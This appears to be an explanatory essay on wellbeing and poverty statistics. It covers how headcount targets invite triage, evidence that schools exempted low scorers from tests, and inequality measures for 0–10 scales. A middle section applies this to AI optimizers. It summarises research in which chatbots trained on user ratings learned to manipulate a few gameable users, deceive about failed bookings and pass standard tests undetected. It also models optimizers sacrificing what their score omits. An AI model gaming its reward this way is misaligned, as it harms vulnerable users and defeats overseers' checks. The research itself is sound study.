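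If the official can't take that point, the two spare points are useless under a headcount target. The World Bank textbook gives a similar example with money. The poverty line is $1,100, four people are below it, and the budget is $1,000. The policymaker first gives $100 to a person who has $1,000, then $300 to a person who has $800. The remaining $600 can't lift either of the other two over the line, so the policymaker has no incentive to spend it, although those two have an average of only $90.

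Sen's index doesn't reliably prevent triage either. In the example with four points, it is 0.30 if three people cross the line and 0.33 if nobody does, so triage scores better. Bourguignon and Fields found that the best policy under this index is sometimes to help the poorest, sometimes the richest of the poor, and sometimes both. In one of their examples, ten of 100 people are below a line of $20. One has ten cents, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. With $10.10 to spend, the best policy is to give ten cents to the richest of the ten, which brings that person up to the line, and the remaining $10 to the poorest.

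Helping people near the line may sometimes also be right because it may cost less. Moving somebody from 4 to 5 might take a bus pass, while moving somebody from 1 to 2 might take a year of psychiatric care. An official trying to raise the mean would also consider these costs. But a headcount target rewards helping people near the line even when the worst off are cheaper to help. If the same sum could move one person from 1 to 4 or another from 4 to 5, an official with a headcount target would choose the second person, because only that person would cross the line.

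### What squared gaps assume about the scale

Unlike a headcount, squaring the gaps requires the steps on the scale to be equal. Suppose the step from 4 to 5 is as large as ten of the steps below it. Measured in those smaller steps, people at 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 10, 11, 12 and 13 below the line. The squared gaps now total 313 if three people cross the line and 542 if nobody does, so triage scores better on the measure that was supposed to prevent it.

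Sufficientarians, who think it matters most that people have enough, might say that crossing some line is that important, though not necessarily the line between 4 and 5 on a survey.

The formula also includes a judgement about which improvements matter more, and the weights it gives them do not come from evidence about people's lives. With the line at 5, raising someone from 1 to 2 reduces the squared gaps by seven, while raising someone from 4 to 5 reduces them by one, so the first improvement counts seven times as much. With the line at 7, it would count only 2.2 times as much.

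An office that doesn't want to assume equal steps could publish headcounts for every line. If one outcome has fewer people below some lines and no more below any other, it is at least as good by every headcount and by squared gaps, however unequal the steps are. This test often gives no answer. In the example, triage leaves more people at 2 or below, while the alternative leaves more at 4 or below, so choosing between them means judging which matters more.

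Publishing the average score of the remaining low scorers is misleading. Under triage, this average falls from 2.8 to 1.5 even though nobody's score has fallen. The fall is a composition effect, caused by the highest scorers leaving the group.

### Evidence from school tests

The best evidence that people respond to headcount targets in this way comes from American schools. Texas judged its schools partly by how many pupils passed a state test. In *Below the bubble*, Booher-Jennings (2005) studied how one urban elementary school responded. Teachers there created the appearance of improvement through what she called "educational triage", diverting resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they believed were close to passing.

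That study shows how triage happens, but one school can't show how common it is. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, looked at test scores across Chicago after two reforms that held schools to account for their results, one of them in 1996. Their findings differ by how well pupils had been doing beforehand:

| Prior achievement | Change in maths and reading scores |
|---|---|
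| Lowest | No improvement |
| Middle | Improvement |
| Highest | Mixed evidence of improvement |

Teachers would produce this pattern if they concentrated on pupils near the pass mark. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of pass mark determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. The scores alone don't show how teachers spent their time, and lessons pitched at the middle of the class might produce a similar pattern. But the Texas study found that teachers deliberately favoured pupils near the threshold, which makes triage a likely explanation in Chicago too.

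The height of the line determines who benefits from triage. If most pupils can pass easily, those just below the mark are among the weakest, and triage helps them. With a high standard, the pupils just below it are doing fairly well, and the weakest are a long way from passing. By this reasoning, the UK's low-satisfaction line is comparatively good, because about 95% of adults are above it. Even people who score 4 are doing worse than nearly everyone else, so a government that helped only them would still be helping people who need it, but would neglect those at 0, 1 and 2.

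### Has triage happened with wellbeing targets?

There seems to be no documented case of triage under a wellbeing target. That isn't very reassuring, because the share of low scorers in the UK became a headline measure only in February 2026, and ONS publishes it to describe how people are doing, not to reward or punish officials.

Triage would also be harder for a government than for a teacher. A teacher knows which pupils are close to passing, but a minister doesn't know who answered 4 in an anonymous survey, and most low scorers were never in the sample. A minister could still favour groups that tend to score just below the line, for example by prioritising people with mild depression over people with severe psychosis, but this would be much cruder triage.

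The risk of triage, where help goes first to people just below the threshold, is greater in a programme that measures its own clients. Suppose a council pays a charity for each client whose life satisfaction rises from 4 or below to 5 or above. The charity asks for a score at the first appointment, so it knows who is at 4 and who is at 1, and it loses money if it spends a year helping someone move from 1 to 3. To check for triage, the council could compare clients' progress at each starting score. If those who began at 4 improved much more than those who began at 1, triage might be the reason, but people at 1 may also be harder to help. The council would therefore also need to check how many hours of help each group received.

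## How an optimizer would use these gaps

The charity paid by the council could look better without helping anyone. If the council judges it by its clients' average score at the end of the year, it can stop calling the ones who are doing badly. An optimizer is any agent, human or machine, that picks actions because they raise a given score. One that worked on a national wellbeing figure would have the same option on a larger scale. The argument that it would use it runs like this:

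1. Somebody rewards the agent for the published figure.
2. Some of the agent's possible actions change whom the survey counts, or put losses on people it doesn't count.
3. Some of those actions raise the figure more cheaply than better lives would.
4. The agent chooses the cheapest way it can find to raise the figure.

If all four are true, the agent will use the gaps unless something stops it. It doesn't have to wish anyone harm or even know the gaps exist. A council that tries different policies and keeps the ones that are followed by a rise in the figure may keep some that drive unhappy people out of the survey.

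The first premise is only a supposition for national wellbeing figures, and none of the research on machines discussed below involved training a system on such a figure. But American states have rewarded and punished schools for their pupils' average results, and AI companies are increasingly interested in training chatbots on their users' ratings.

### Four routes to the same figure

Leaving weights aside, the published mean is

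$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,r_i\,s_i}{\sum_i f_i\,r_i}$$

where $s_i$ is person $i$'s score, $f_i$ is 1 if the sampling frame covers them and 0 if it doesn't, and $r_i$ is 1 if they would answer and 0 if they wouldn't. An agent can raise the mean by changing any of the three.

In the town, the 980 adults in households average 7.5 and the other 20 average 4, so the average for all 1,000 is 7.43. Each row of the table starts from these figures.

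| What the agent brings about | Published mean | Mean of all 1,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Better lives: 49 people in households gain a point each | 7.55 | 7.48 |
| Shifted losses: the same 49 gain a point each, but cuts elsewhere take three points from each of the 20 outside households | 7.55 | 7.42 |
| Changed response: 14 people who score 4 stop answering | 7.55 | 7.43 |
| Changed membership: 14 people who score 4 move into a hostel, where they still score 4 | 7.55 | 7.43 |

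Only the first row is good for the town as a whole, but a reader of the published mean couldn't tell it from the others. Reaching the same mean by helping people requires successfully helping 49 of them, while 14 absences are enough.

These actions can look innocent. A department could end evening survey calls to save money, and so lose more unhappy respondents than happy ones. Rising rents can lift a street's average wellbeing without anyone planning it, and an optimizer might raise rents to get that effect.

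There is also a fifth route, which the formula doesn't show. An agent may be able to change a person's score without improving that person's life, because the score is only what the person reports.

### Why losing somebody looks like curing them

Suppose $n$ people answer, with a mean of $\bar{s}$, and one of them, whose score is $x$, drops out. The new mean is

$$\bar{s}' = \frac{n\,\bar{s} - x}{n-1}$$

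Dropping her has the same effect on the mean as keeping her and raising her score from $x$ to the new mean, $\bar{s}'$, because adding a person whose score equals the mean leaves it unchanged.

If the town's survey loses a woman who scores 1, the remaining 979 people have a total of 7,349 points and an average of 7.507. To reach the same average by helping her, the council would have to raise her score from 1 to 7.51. A year of good psychiatric care that took her from 1 to 4 would add about 0.003 to the average, less than half the 0.007 added by losing her.

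ONS's six-month residency rule makes this worse, because a long hospital admission would raise the mean as much as a near-complete cure, whether or not the treatment worked. If she then came home much improved, with a score of 4, the mean would fall from 7.507 to 7.503, so an agent rewarded for the mean would prefer her to stay in hospital.

The share of low scorers has the same flaw. In the town, it falls from 40 in 980 to 39 in 979 if she leaves, and to 39 in 980 if she recovers.

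Weighting reduces the benefit of losing people to nonresponse. If ONS weights by tenure and she rents, losing her changes the figure as if her score had risen to the average of the other renters who answered, which might be 6. That still raises the figure more than bringing her actual score to 4 would.

### Schools that changed who took the test

Schools provide some of the best evidence of how people respond when they are rewarded for raising an average, because they had a published score and legal ways to leave pupils out of it.

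In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) studied Florida, which began using a new test to identify low-performing schools in the 1996–97 school year. The scores of pupils in most disability categories didn't count. Figlio and Getzler had more than four million records from six large counties from 1991 to 1999, each covering one pupil in one year. They compared the same pupils before and after the test was introduced, so fixed differences between children can't explain the results.

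After testing began, a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category rose by 5.6 percentage points, in a sample where only 8.9% of pupils were in one. That estimate is probably too high, because classification was already increasing and the overall rate rose by only two points, from 8.8% in the year before the test to 10.8% in 1998–99. When Figlio and Getzler allowed for the trend, the rise among better-off pupils shrank to about one point. The rise among pupils poor enough to qualify for free lunches was 3.9 points larger, although the difference was as low as 1.6 points in a smaller sample of two counties.

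The timing is more persuasive. Fourth grade was the first year in which a pupil's result had consequences for the school. Among poorer pupils not yet classified as disabled, the share who entered an exempt category between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8% after the test was introduced. No other grade transition examined showed a significant increase, and better-off pupils showed none at all.

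According to Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006), Figlio also examined 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools in which the school suspended two pupils, and compared the two punishments. Lower-achieving pupils were suspended for 2.35 days on average, and higher-achieving pupils for 1.91. The gap grew substantially around the time of the test, but only in the grades where results counted. Jay Greene, an education professor at the University of Arkansas, told Education Week that the study was valid but the effects were relatively minimal.

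Florida's education department replied that the incentive no longer existed, because since 2002 it had rewarded schools for improvement instead of overall performance. This is only a partial answer, because a school rewarded for average improvement can still gain by losing the pupils who would improve least.

Texas had a more elaborate system, which rated schools by the share of pupils who passed and required good enough results from white, Hispanic, black and poor pupils separately. The ratings left out about a quarter of pupils, for reasons such as special education, limited English, absence or a recent move. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, describe a school that expects 68% of its pupils to pass and needs 70%. With 100 pupils, it could teach two more well enough to pass, or exempt three who would have failed, since 68 out of 97 is 70.1%.

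Cullen and Reback tested whether schools behaved this way in two ways:

1. They compared ethnic groups within the same school. When a group's expected results were holding down the school's rating, its exemption rate rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to other groups, after allowing for each group's usual trend. The rise was 2.3 points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 for black pupils, with no similar effect for white pupils.
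2. They calculated how much a few extra exemptions would improve each school's chance of a better rating. Where this benefit had grown since the year before and the rating at stake was the same, schools were 3.4 points more likely to increase exemptions. The exemption rate itself rose by only 0.4 points.

They call the gaming moderate, which seems right. The second test's result lost most of its statistical significance once they allowed for each school's own trend. They also cite Hanushek and Raymond's comparison of states, which found no link between strong accountability policies and special education rates. State averages could easily miss exemptions concentrated in a few groups, but the finding makes it doubtful that gaming was extensive everywhere.

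Other Texas evidence concerns pupils who left the tested group altogether. *Accountability Texas-style* (Cloaking Inequity, 2012) summarises a study that linked higher tenth-grade scores to more pupils repeating ninth grade or disappearing from school. However, Cullen and Reback cite work by Carnoy and colleagues showing that the increase in minority pupils repeating grades began before the rating system.

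Not every school responded by cheating the figure. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that pupils in Texas schools at risk of falling below the minimum standard went on to do better, graduating from four-year colleges more often and earning more at 25. Higher-performing schools that wanted a favourable rating seem mainly to have exempted low scorers. This harmed those pupils, who were later less likely to finish college and earned less. So even under one set of rules, the premise that leaving people out is easier than helping them holds only for some agents.

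### What happens to whatever a score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what a robot would do to things its designers care about but leave out of its score. In the model, a human cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's score depends on only some of these features, and limited resources force trade-offs among all of them.

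Their first theorem is that if the robot's efforts settle at a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something in its score, so it would not have settled.

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. The system's designers value the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If all four start at 5, the sum is 20. A system scored only on revenue and engagement will end with those two at about 7.1 and the others at 0. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the sum the designers value falls from 20 to 14.1.

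The town fits the model if each adult's wellbeing is a feature and the score covers only the 980 adults who live in households. The wellbeing of the other 20 then ends up at 0.

A stronger theorem, which needs two more assumptions, is that the robot will eventually make things worse than any given level. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to outweigh everything the robot gains. The second assumption fails if the scale stops at 0 and people's scores simply add up. The 20 can lose only 80 points in total, and a gain of 0.09 for each of the 980 would outweigh that loss. Whether the result is a disaster then depends on how much extra weight the people at the bottom deserve.

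The model also assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees something useful, which won't always be true of people. Neglecting a care-home resident may save nothing, and it may make her daughter, whom the survey counts, miserable.

The size of a gap in a figure can be a poor guide to the harm it does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the reward is correct except that it also gives the agent a little for reaching an intermediate state on the way to the real goal. The agent can collect this small reward at every step, but after reaching the goal it has to wait a very long time for another chance. If the goal is worth 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, pursuing it yields about 0.1 per step. Staying in the intermediate state yields 5 per step, so the agent never goes on to the goal. The case is artificial, but it suggests asking how often an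 agent can exploit an error as well as how large the error is.

### Chatbots that singled out 2% of users

Theorems can't show that a machine would find such a gap. The closest evidence comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models, the systems behind chatbots, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other language models.

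In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Most would give good ratings for good advice, but a few were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. A description of each user contained clues about which kind they were. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and treated nearly everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call the gameable users gullible.

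These users' ratings counted in full toward the score, and the chatbot raised them by doing harm. This is the fifth route, changing answers without improving lives. The experiment supports the last premise because training for higher ratings was enough to make the model treat the 2% differently, without anyone telling it to.

The harm was also hard to detect. On standard tests for toxic language and for telling users what they want to hear, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. A tester who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users.

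Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. The exception was a booking chatbot that had learned to lie about failed bookings, which stopped lying but learned to talk users out of their trips.

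The main weakness is that the experiment used simulated users, not real people. The simulated users came in two recognisable kinds, and real ones may be harder to tell apart. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small share of real users would reward harmful answers. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure the share.

A small share of a chatbot's users can be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of crisis in a given week. The first two rows below come from the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, and the share in the third comes from Dataconomy.

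| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The people in these groups would barely affect an average over all users. If all 560,000 people in the first row went from rating ChatGPT 10 out of 10 to rating it 0, the average would fall by 0.007 points, about as much as the town's mean rises when the town loses one unhappy woman. The groups may overlap, the signs aren't diagnoses, and the figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse.

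The result also depends on whether an average is taken over messages or users. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages. The corresponding figure for users is 0.07%, so an average over messages would give these signs a seventh of the weight.

Scoring these groups separately can help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis, and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Williams and colleagues found that a model's test scores can improve while it still harms the users it targets.

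### What might stop it

A chatbot can't redraw a sampling frame. UK ministers don't choose whom the ONS interviews, but their decisions about prisons, care homes and housing move people in and out of the frame. As American prisons grew, the household survey missed more jobless men, even if nobody intended this.

A national figure is also a poor signal to learn from. With 20,000 answers a quarter, the UK mean has to change by about 0.035 before the change is statistically significant. To raise the mean that much by removing people who score 3 from the average, an agent would have to remove about 0.8% of adults, roughly 400,000 people. Trial and error wouldn't reliably detect the effect of removing fewer. The chatbots could learn to exploit 2% of users because they got a rating for every conversation. An agent that could see individual answers, or that understood how ONS calculates the mean,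 wouldn't have this problem.

Audits make it riskier to leave people out. Texas threatened to audit schools that exempted more pupils than they provided special services for, which may be one reason the effects there were modest. A later federal law required 95% of pupils in the tested grades to take part. Even under a 95% rule, leaving out the lowest 5% in the town's original table of scores, or 49 people, would raise the mean from 7.50 to 7.66 and remove every low scorer. UK household surveys couldn't meet such a rule, because their latest response rates are all below 50%.

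Closing one gap can also move the problem elsewhere. Cullen and Reback cite research by Deere and Strayer on special education pupils in Texas. The share of these pupils who sat the test had been growing, but it began to fall when Texas started to count their scores.

Publishing several indicators protects less when they all come from the same survey answers. Losing the woman who scores 1 improves the mean, the share of low scorers and the squared gaps all at once. Indicators from other sources, such as death records and prison counts, are harder to improve by losing respondents. Cloaking Inequity notes that gains on the Texas state test didn't show up on another test that carried no rewards or punishments.

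Separate figures for each group can backfire. Texas set requirements for ethnic groups to make schools help every group, but these gave schools a reason to exempt black and Hispanic pupils. Figlio and Getzler predicted another trick under the federal law, which set targets for disabled pupils as a group. Schools could raise that group's pass rate by classifying able pupils with mild dyslexia as disabled, which would be a deliberate Will Rogers effect.

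Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two safeguards work in their model. The robot can keep every omitted feature at its present level, or the human can revise the score at regular intervals. Revision guarantees improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react, and if the human can still change the robot's goal. Both safeguards need information that a wellbeing survey lacks. In the model, the human sees the whole state of the world before each revision. An official who saw only the survey wouldn't know that wellbeing had fallen from 4 to 1 among the 20 people outside households.

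A cheaper safeguard for people who have already answered once is to keep their last score in the average until somebody finds out how they are. If the woman who scores 1 disappears and still counts as a 1, the mean stays at 7.5 and the agent gains nothing from her absence. Her old score may become wrong, but if she recovers, the agent has a reason to find her and ask again. This safeguard can't protect people who have never answered a survey.

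## Measuring inequality of wellbeing on a 0 to 10 scale

When ten people in the town fell from 7 to 2 and 97 others gained a point, the mean rose, but the scores also became more spread out. A statistics office could publish a measure of this spread, or dispersion, beside the mean to give readers some warning that a higher average had come with losses. Jenkins (2019), in *Better Off?*, notes that the World Happiness Report, an annual international comparison, already reports the standard deviation for this purpose.

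### Five measures of spread

1. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
2. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean. Economists mostly use it for income.
3. The Allison–Foster index is the average score of people at or above the median minus the average score of people below it.
4. The downward-looking Cowell–Flachaire index uses only people's places in the order. Each person's status is the share of people whose score is the same as theirs or lower.
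5. The upward-looking Cowell–Flachaire index uses the share of people whose score is the same or higher.

If $s_i$ is person $i$'s score, $\bar{s}$ the mean, $n$ the number of people and $r_i$ person $i$'s status, then the standard deviation, the Gini coefficient and the simplest form of the Cowell–Flachaire indices are

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2} \qquad G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{s}}\sum_i\sum_j |s_i-s_j| \qquad I = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln r_i$$

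*The Relationship Between Subjective Wellbeing and Subjective Wellbeing Inequality* (Grimes, Jenkins and Tranquilli, 2022) describes the last three measures in more detail. The table applies all five measures to the town's 980 adults in households. Its last column shows a different year, in which the 200 people at 9 drop to 8 and everyone else's score stays the same.

| Measure | At the start | Ten fall from 7 to 2, 97 rise from 8 to 9 | The 200 people at 9 drop to 8 |
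|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.50 | 7.55 | 7.30 |
| Standard deviation | 1.20 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.085 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| Allison–Foster | 1.97 | 2.26 | 1.60 |
| Cowell–Flachaire, downward | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Cowell–Flachaire, upward | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Four of the five measures rise in the year when ten people's scores fall sharply, so publishing any one of those four would have given a warning. But part of the rise comes from the 97 people who gained a point. If they had gained it and nobody had fallen, the standard deviation would still have risen, to 1.27. The upward-looking Cowell–Flachaire index falls because more people now share the highest score, which counts as a move towards equality on that index.

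The Gini coefficient is a poor choice for wellbeing scores because it divides by the mean. That makes sense for income, since converting pounds to euros shouldn't change measured inequality. But a 0 to 10 scale could just as well run from 1 to 11, and that change alone would lower the Gini. If half a group scores 4 and half scores 6, the Gini is 0.10. If everyone gains three points, it drops to 0.06, although the gap between the two halves is the same. Happier countries will therefore tend to look more equal on the Gini even when their scores are just as spread out.

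### The ends of the scale

Nobody can score below 0 or above 10, so the mean limits how far the scores can spread. For any score $s$ in that range, $s^2$ is at most $10s$. If the mean is $m$, the average of the squared scores is at most $10m$, and so

$$\sigma^2 = \overline{s^2} - m^2 \le 10m - m^2 = m(10-m)$$

When the mean score is $m$, the largest possible standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(10-m)}$, which requires everyone to score either 0 or 10. It is 5 when the mean is 5, 4.33 when the mean is 7.5, and 3 when the mean is 9.

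Real countries are well below these limits, but many people's scores are close to the top of the scale. If everybody's life improved equally, people at 7 could move to 8, but people at 10 would stay at 10. The standard deviation would fall even though people's lives were as unequal as before.

Delhey and Kohler proposed dividing the standard deviation by the largest value possible given the country's mean. This can overcorrect. If two countries both have a standard deviation of 1.5 and their means are 5 and 8, the corrected figures are 0.30 and 0.38. The happier country then looks more unequal, which is wrong if the top of the scale limited few of its people's answers.

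### What if the steps are unequal?

Suppose half the people in village A score 5 and half score 9, while in village B half score 3 and half score 6. The standard deviation is 2 in A and 1.5 in B, so A appears more unequal. But the scores only rank people, and the satisfaction levels behind scores of 3, 5, 6 and 9 might be 1, 5, 5.5 and 6. The standard deviation would then be 0.5 in A and 2.25 in B, making B more unequal.

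Changing the numbers assigned to the answers can also reverse which of two groups has the higher average. Jenkins repeats an example from Allison and Foster with two groups of ten people and a scale from 1 to 5. The first group has two people at each score. The second has three people at 1, two at 2, one each at 3 and 4, and three at 5. The first group's mean is 3.0 and the second's is 2.9. If the top answer stands for 10 instead of 5, the means become 4.0 and 4.4. Allison and Foster also found such a reversal in real data on self-rated health.

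The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made the argument general in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Surveys put a continuous feeling into a few ordered boxes, and ranking two groups by their average feeling requires strong assumptions about how it varies inside and beyond those boxes. Even if the feeling, $h$, follows a bell curve in both groups, stretching the scale can reverse their ranking whenever their spreads differ. If a group has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $e^{ch}$ replaces $h$ for some positive $c$, the group's new mean is

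$$e^{\,c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

A large enough $c$ gives the group with the wider spread the higher mean. If that group already had the higher mean, stretching the bottom of the scale instead, with $-e^{-ch}$, can give it the lower mean.

In practice, such a reversal may require a very odd scale. Suppose one group has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and another has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. The less satisfied group overtakes only if $c$ is above 0.57. Each step on the scale would have to be at least 1.77 times as large as the one below it, making the step from 9 to 10 about 170 times the step from 0 to 1, which few people would believe. This fits Kaiser and Vendrik's reply to the critics. *Does life-satisfaction inequality measure societal inequality?* (Barrington-Leigh, 2026) summarises their view that relabelling can reverse results but probably doesn't in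 practice. The reply is weaker for groups whose means are close together, because a less uneven scale can reverse their order.

The time people take to answer gives some evidence of where their satisfaction lies within the range covered by a score. People whose satisfaction is well clear of the boundary between two answers tend to choose faster than people near it. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer tested this idea with an online survey in *Happy Times* (2023). They rejected some of the usual assumptions about the distribution of underlying satisfaction, but their evidence was broadly consistent with the conclusions researchers draw from those assumptions.

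All of this assumes that different people use the scale the same way. Jenkins thinks that is more plausible for one country over a few years than for countries as different as New Zealand and South Africa.

### Measures that need only the order

Allison and Foster also offer a test of spread that works however the answers are labelled. One set of scores is more spread out than another if both have the same median, the first has at least as many people as the second at or below each score under the median, and it has no more people at or below each score from the median upwards. The town's scores became more spread out by this test, however the answers are labelled, because the median is 8 in both years, and in the year of the ten falls more people are at or below 2, 4 and 6 and fewer are at or below 8. But the test cannot compare sets with different medians, and the Allison–Foster index itself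 depends on the labels.

The Cowell–Flachaire indices always produce a result, and relabelling never changes it, but they ignore how far apart people are. In both villages, half the people have a downward-looking status of 0.5 and half have a status of 1, so the index is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or 0.35. It is also 0.35 if half the people score 7 and half score 8, or if half score 0 and half score 10. It rises to 0.81 if people are spread evenly over all eleven answers, so by this index that society is far less equal than one split between the best and worst possible scores.

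This is a serious flaw for anyone trying to find people whose wellbeing has collapsed. In the town, the downward-looking index would be 0.70 whether the ten people fell to 3 or to 0. In one round of the World Values Survey, Grimes and colleagues found that Britain and Venezuela had identical values on both Cowell–Flachaire indices, although the standard deviation was 1.9 in Britain and 3.0 in Venezuela.

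### Are people less satisfied where satisfaction is more unequal?

If inequality of wellbeing makes people less satisfied, that would be another reason to publish figures on it. Goff, Helliwell and Mayraz (2016), in *Inequality of Subjective Well-Being as a Comprehensive Measure of Inequality*, argue that the spread of life satisfaction is a better guide to overall inequality than the spread of income, because it also reflects differences in health, rights, leisure and anything else people care about. They used four large surveys to test whether people are less satisfied where satisfaction is more spread out.

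They predicted each person's score from the standard deviation of scores in that person's country (or US state) and survey period, controlling for average income and for personal characteristics such as age, sex and marital status. They then did the same with the Gini coefficient of income in place of the standard deviation. In the table, −0.21 means people score 0.21 standard deviations lower, on average, where inequality is one standard deviation higher.

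| Survey | People | Spread of satisfaction | Income Gini | Spread of satisfaction, allowing for the ends of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Social Survey | 303,853 | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| World Values Survey | 271,667 | −0.17 | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Gallup World Poll | 1,256,817 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Gallup-Healthways, US states | 1,363,274 | −0.05 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.03 |

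The association with the spread of satisfaction was stronger than the one with income inequality in three of the surveys, and in the American data only the association with spread was significant. The association with spread hardly changed when both measures were in the same calculation. Goff and colleagues estimate that a fall of one point in the standard deviation goes with as much extra satisfaction as a tripling of GDP per head. They use this to explain why New Zealand, whose standard deviation was about 0.3 lower than that of the United States, had nearly the same mean in 2014 (7.35 against 7.28) despite a GDP per head about 35% lower.

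The ends of the scale could produce such a pattern by themselves, since a high mean squeezes scores together. Goff and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways:

1. They compared people who wanted smaller income differences with people who didn't. The association was stronger among those who wanted smaller differences, which squeezing alone shouldn't cause.
2. They checked whether people trust each other less where satisfaction is more unequal, and then controlled for the mean. If the mean were responsible, the association should have disappeared. In the European data it shrank only from −0.25 to −0.21.
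3. They assumed that true satisfaction is symmetric and continues beyond the ends of the scale, and estimated how much the scale had cut off. This gave the last column of the table.

They conclude that at least two-thirds of the association is real. That is slightly too high, because the World Values Survey figure drops by about two-fifths, leaving about three-fifths. But the assumption of symmetry probably exaggerates the problem, because depression and anxiety may well give true satisfaction a long lower tail. In that case, the top of the scale cuts off less than they assumed.

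Grimes and colleagues repeated the analysis on 302,919 people in the World Values Survey. With the original controls, they got nearly the same result, −0.15. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, the figure shrank to −0.05 and was no longer significant. When they also allowed for changes common to all countries, it was zero. Countries with unequal satisfaction may therefore have lower satisfaction for some lasting reason, such as their institutions or history, rather than because of the inequality itself. The income Gini, by contrast, became significant, at −0.13.

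This is strong evidence against the association in one survey. The association may still hold in the others, because Goff and colleagues also compared places with themselves over time and still found a significant association in all four surveys. However, they did not account for changes common to every country, and doing so might remove the association in those surveys too.

Grimes and colleagues then tried the ordinal indices. People were less satisfied where the upward-looking index was higher and more satisfied where the downward-looking index was higher. The two indices differ only when scores are lopsided, so their average measures inequality and their difference measures lopsidedness. Satisfaction was strongly related to lopsidedness but not significantly related to inequality. People were less satisfied in countries where many had low scores and a few had high ones.

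They suggest that unhappy fellow citizens may make life worse for everyone, perhaps through sympathy or crime, but warn that the link may be merely arithmetical. This warning is very important because each person's score is part of the distribution that is supposed to explain it. A country where most people give low scores will have dissatisfied people even if nobody affects anybody else.

### People who answer only 0, 5 or 10

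Some people use only 0, 5 and 10, picking whichever is nearest to the answer they would give on the full scale. This is more common among people with less education. Suppose half of a group would answer 7 on the full scale and half would answer 8, so the standard deviation is 0.5. If they all round, the 7s become 5s and the 8s become 10s, and the standard deviation rises to 2.5. Relabelling the answers can't undo this, because someone who would have said 3 and someone who would have said 7 both answer 5.

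Barrington-Leigh proves that if a share $\lambda$ of people round in this way, the standard deviation can be wrong by up to $2\sqrt{\lambda}$ in either direction. The group of 7s and 8s reaches that limit, with $\lambda = 1$ and an error of 2. In earlier work he estimated that 20% to 40% of people round, so the error could be as large as 0.9 to 1.3 points, enough to make a fairly equal country look very unequal.

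Barrington-Leigh then estimated the actual error from 300,137 answers to Gallup's ladder question in 135 countries. His model uses people's income, education and sex to predict the answers they would have given on the full scale, and treats an excess of 0s, 5s and 10s as rounding. Rounding had raised the standard deviation in 133 of the countries, but only by 0.09 in the typical one. The largest error was 0.26, in Jamaica, and the UK's was 0.005.

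Correcting for rounding barely changed the ranking of countries by standard deviation. For each measure, the table gives the correlation between the country rankings before and after the correction, where 1 means no country changed place.

| Measure | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.99 |
| Cowell–Flachaire, upward | 0.82 |
| Cowell–Flachaire, downward | 0.74 |
| Share of people not giving the most common answer | 0.02 |

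So rounding most distorts the measures designed to avoid the problem of unequal steps. These measures depend on how many people give each answer or a lower one, and rounding changes those counts most at the answers people choose most often. Goff and colleagues used the last measure in the table, the variation ratio, to defend their result.

Barrington-Leigh also casts doubt on their comparison of people with different views about income differences. He simulated a world in which inequality of satisfaction affected nobody, but less educated people rounded more and were more averse to inequality, and the same pattern appeared. The main association between the mean and the standard deviation shrank only slightly when he corrected for rounding, from −0.90 to −0.82 points of mean satisfaction per point of standard deviation. When he also removed the effect of the ends of the scale, it shrank to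 −0.43. Part of that last drop may come from a change in units, because his fully corrected measure varies more between countries than the ordinary standard deviation does.

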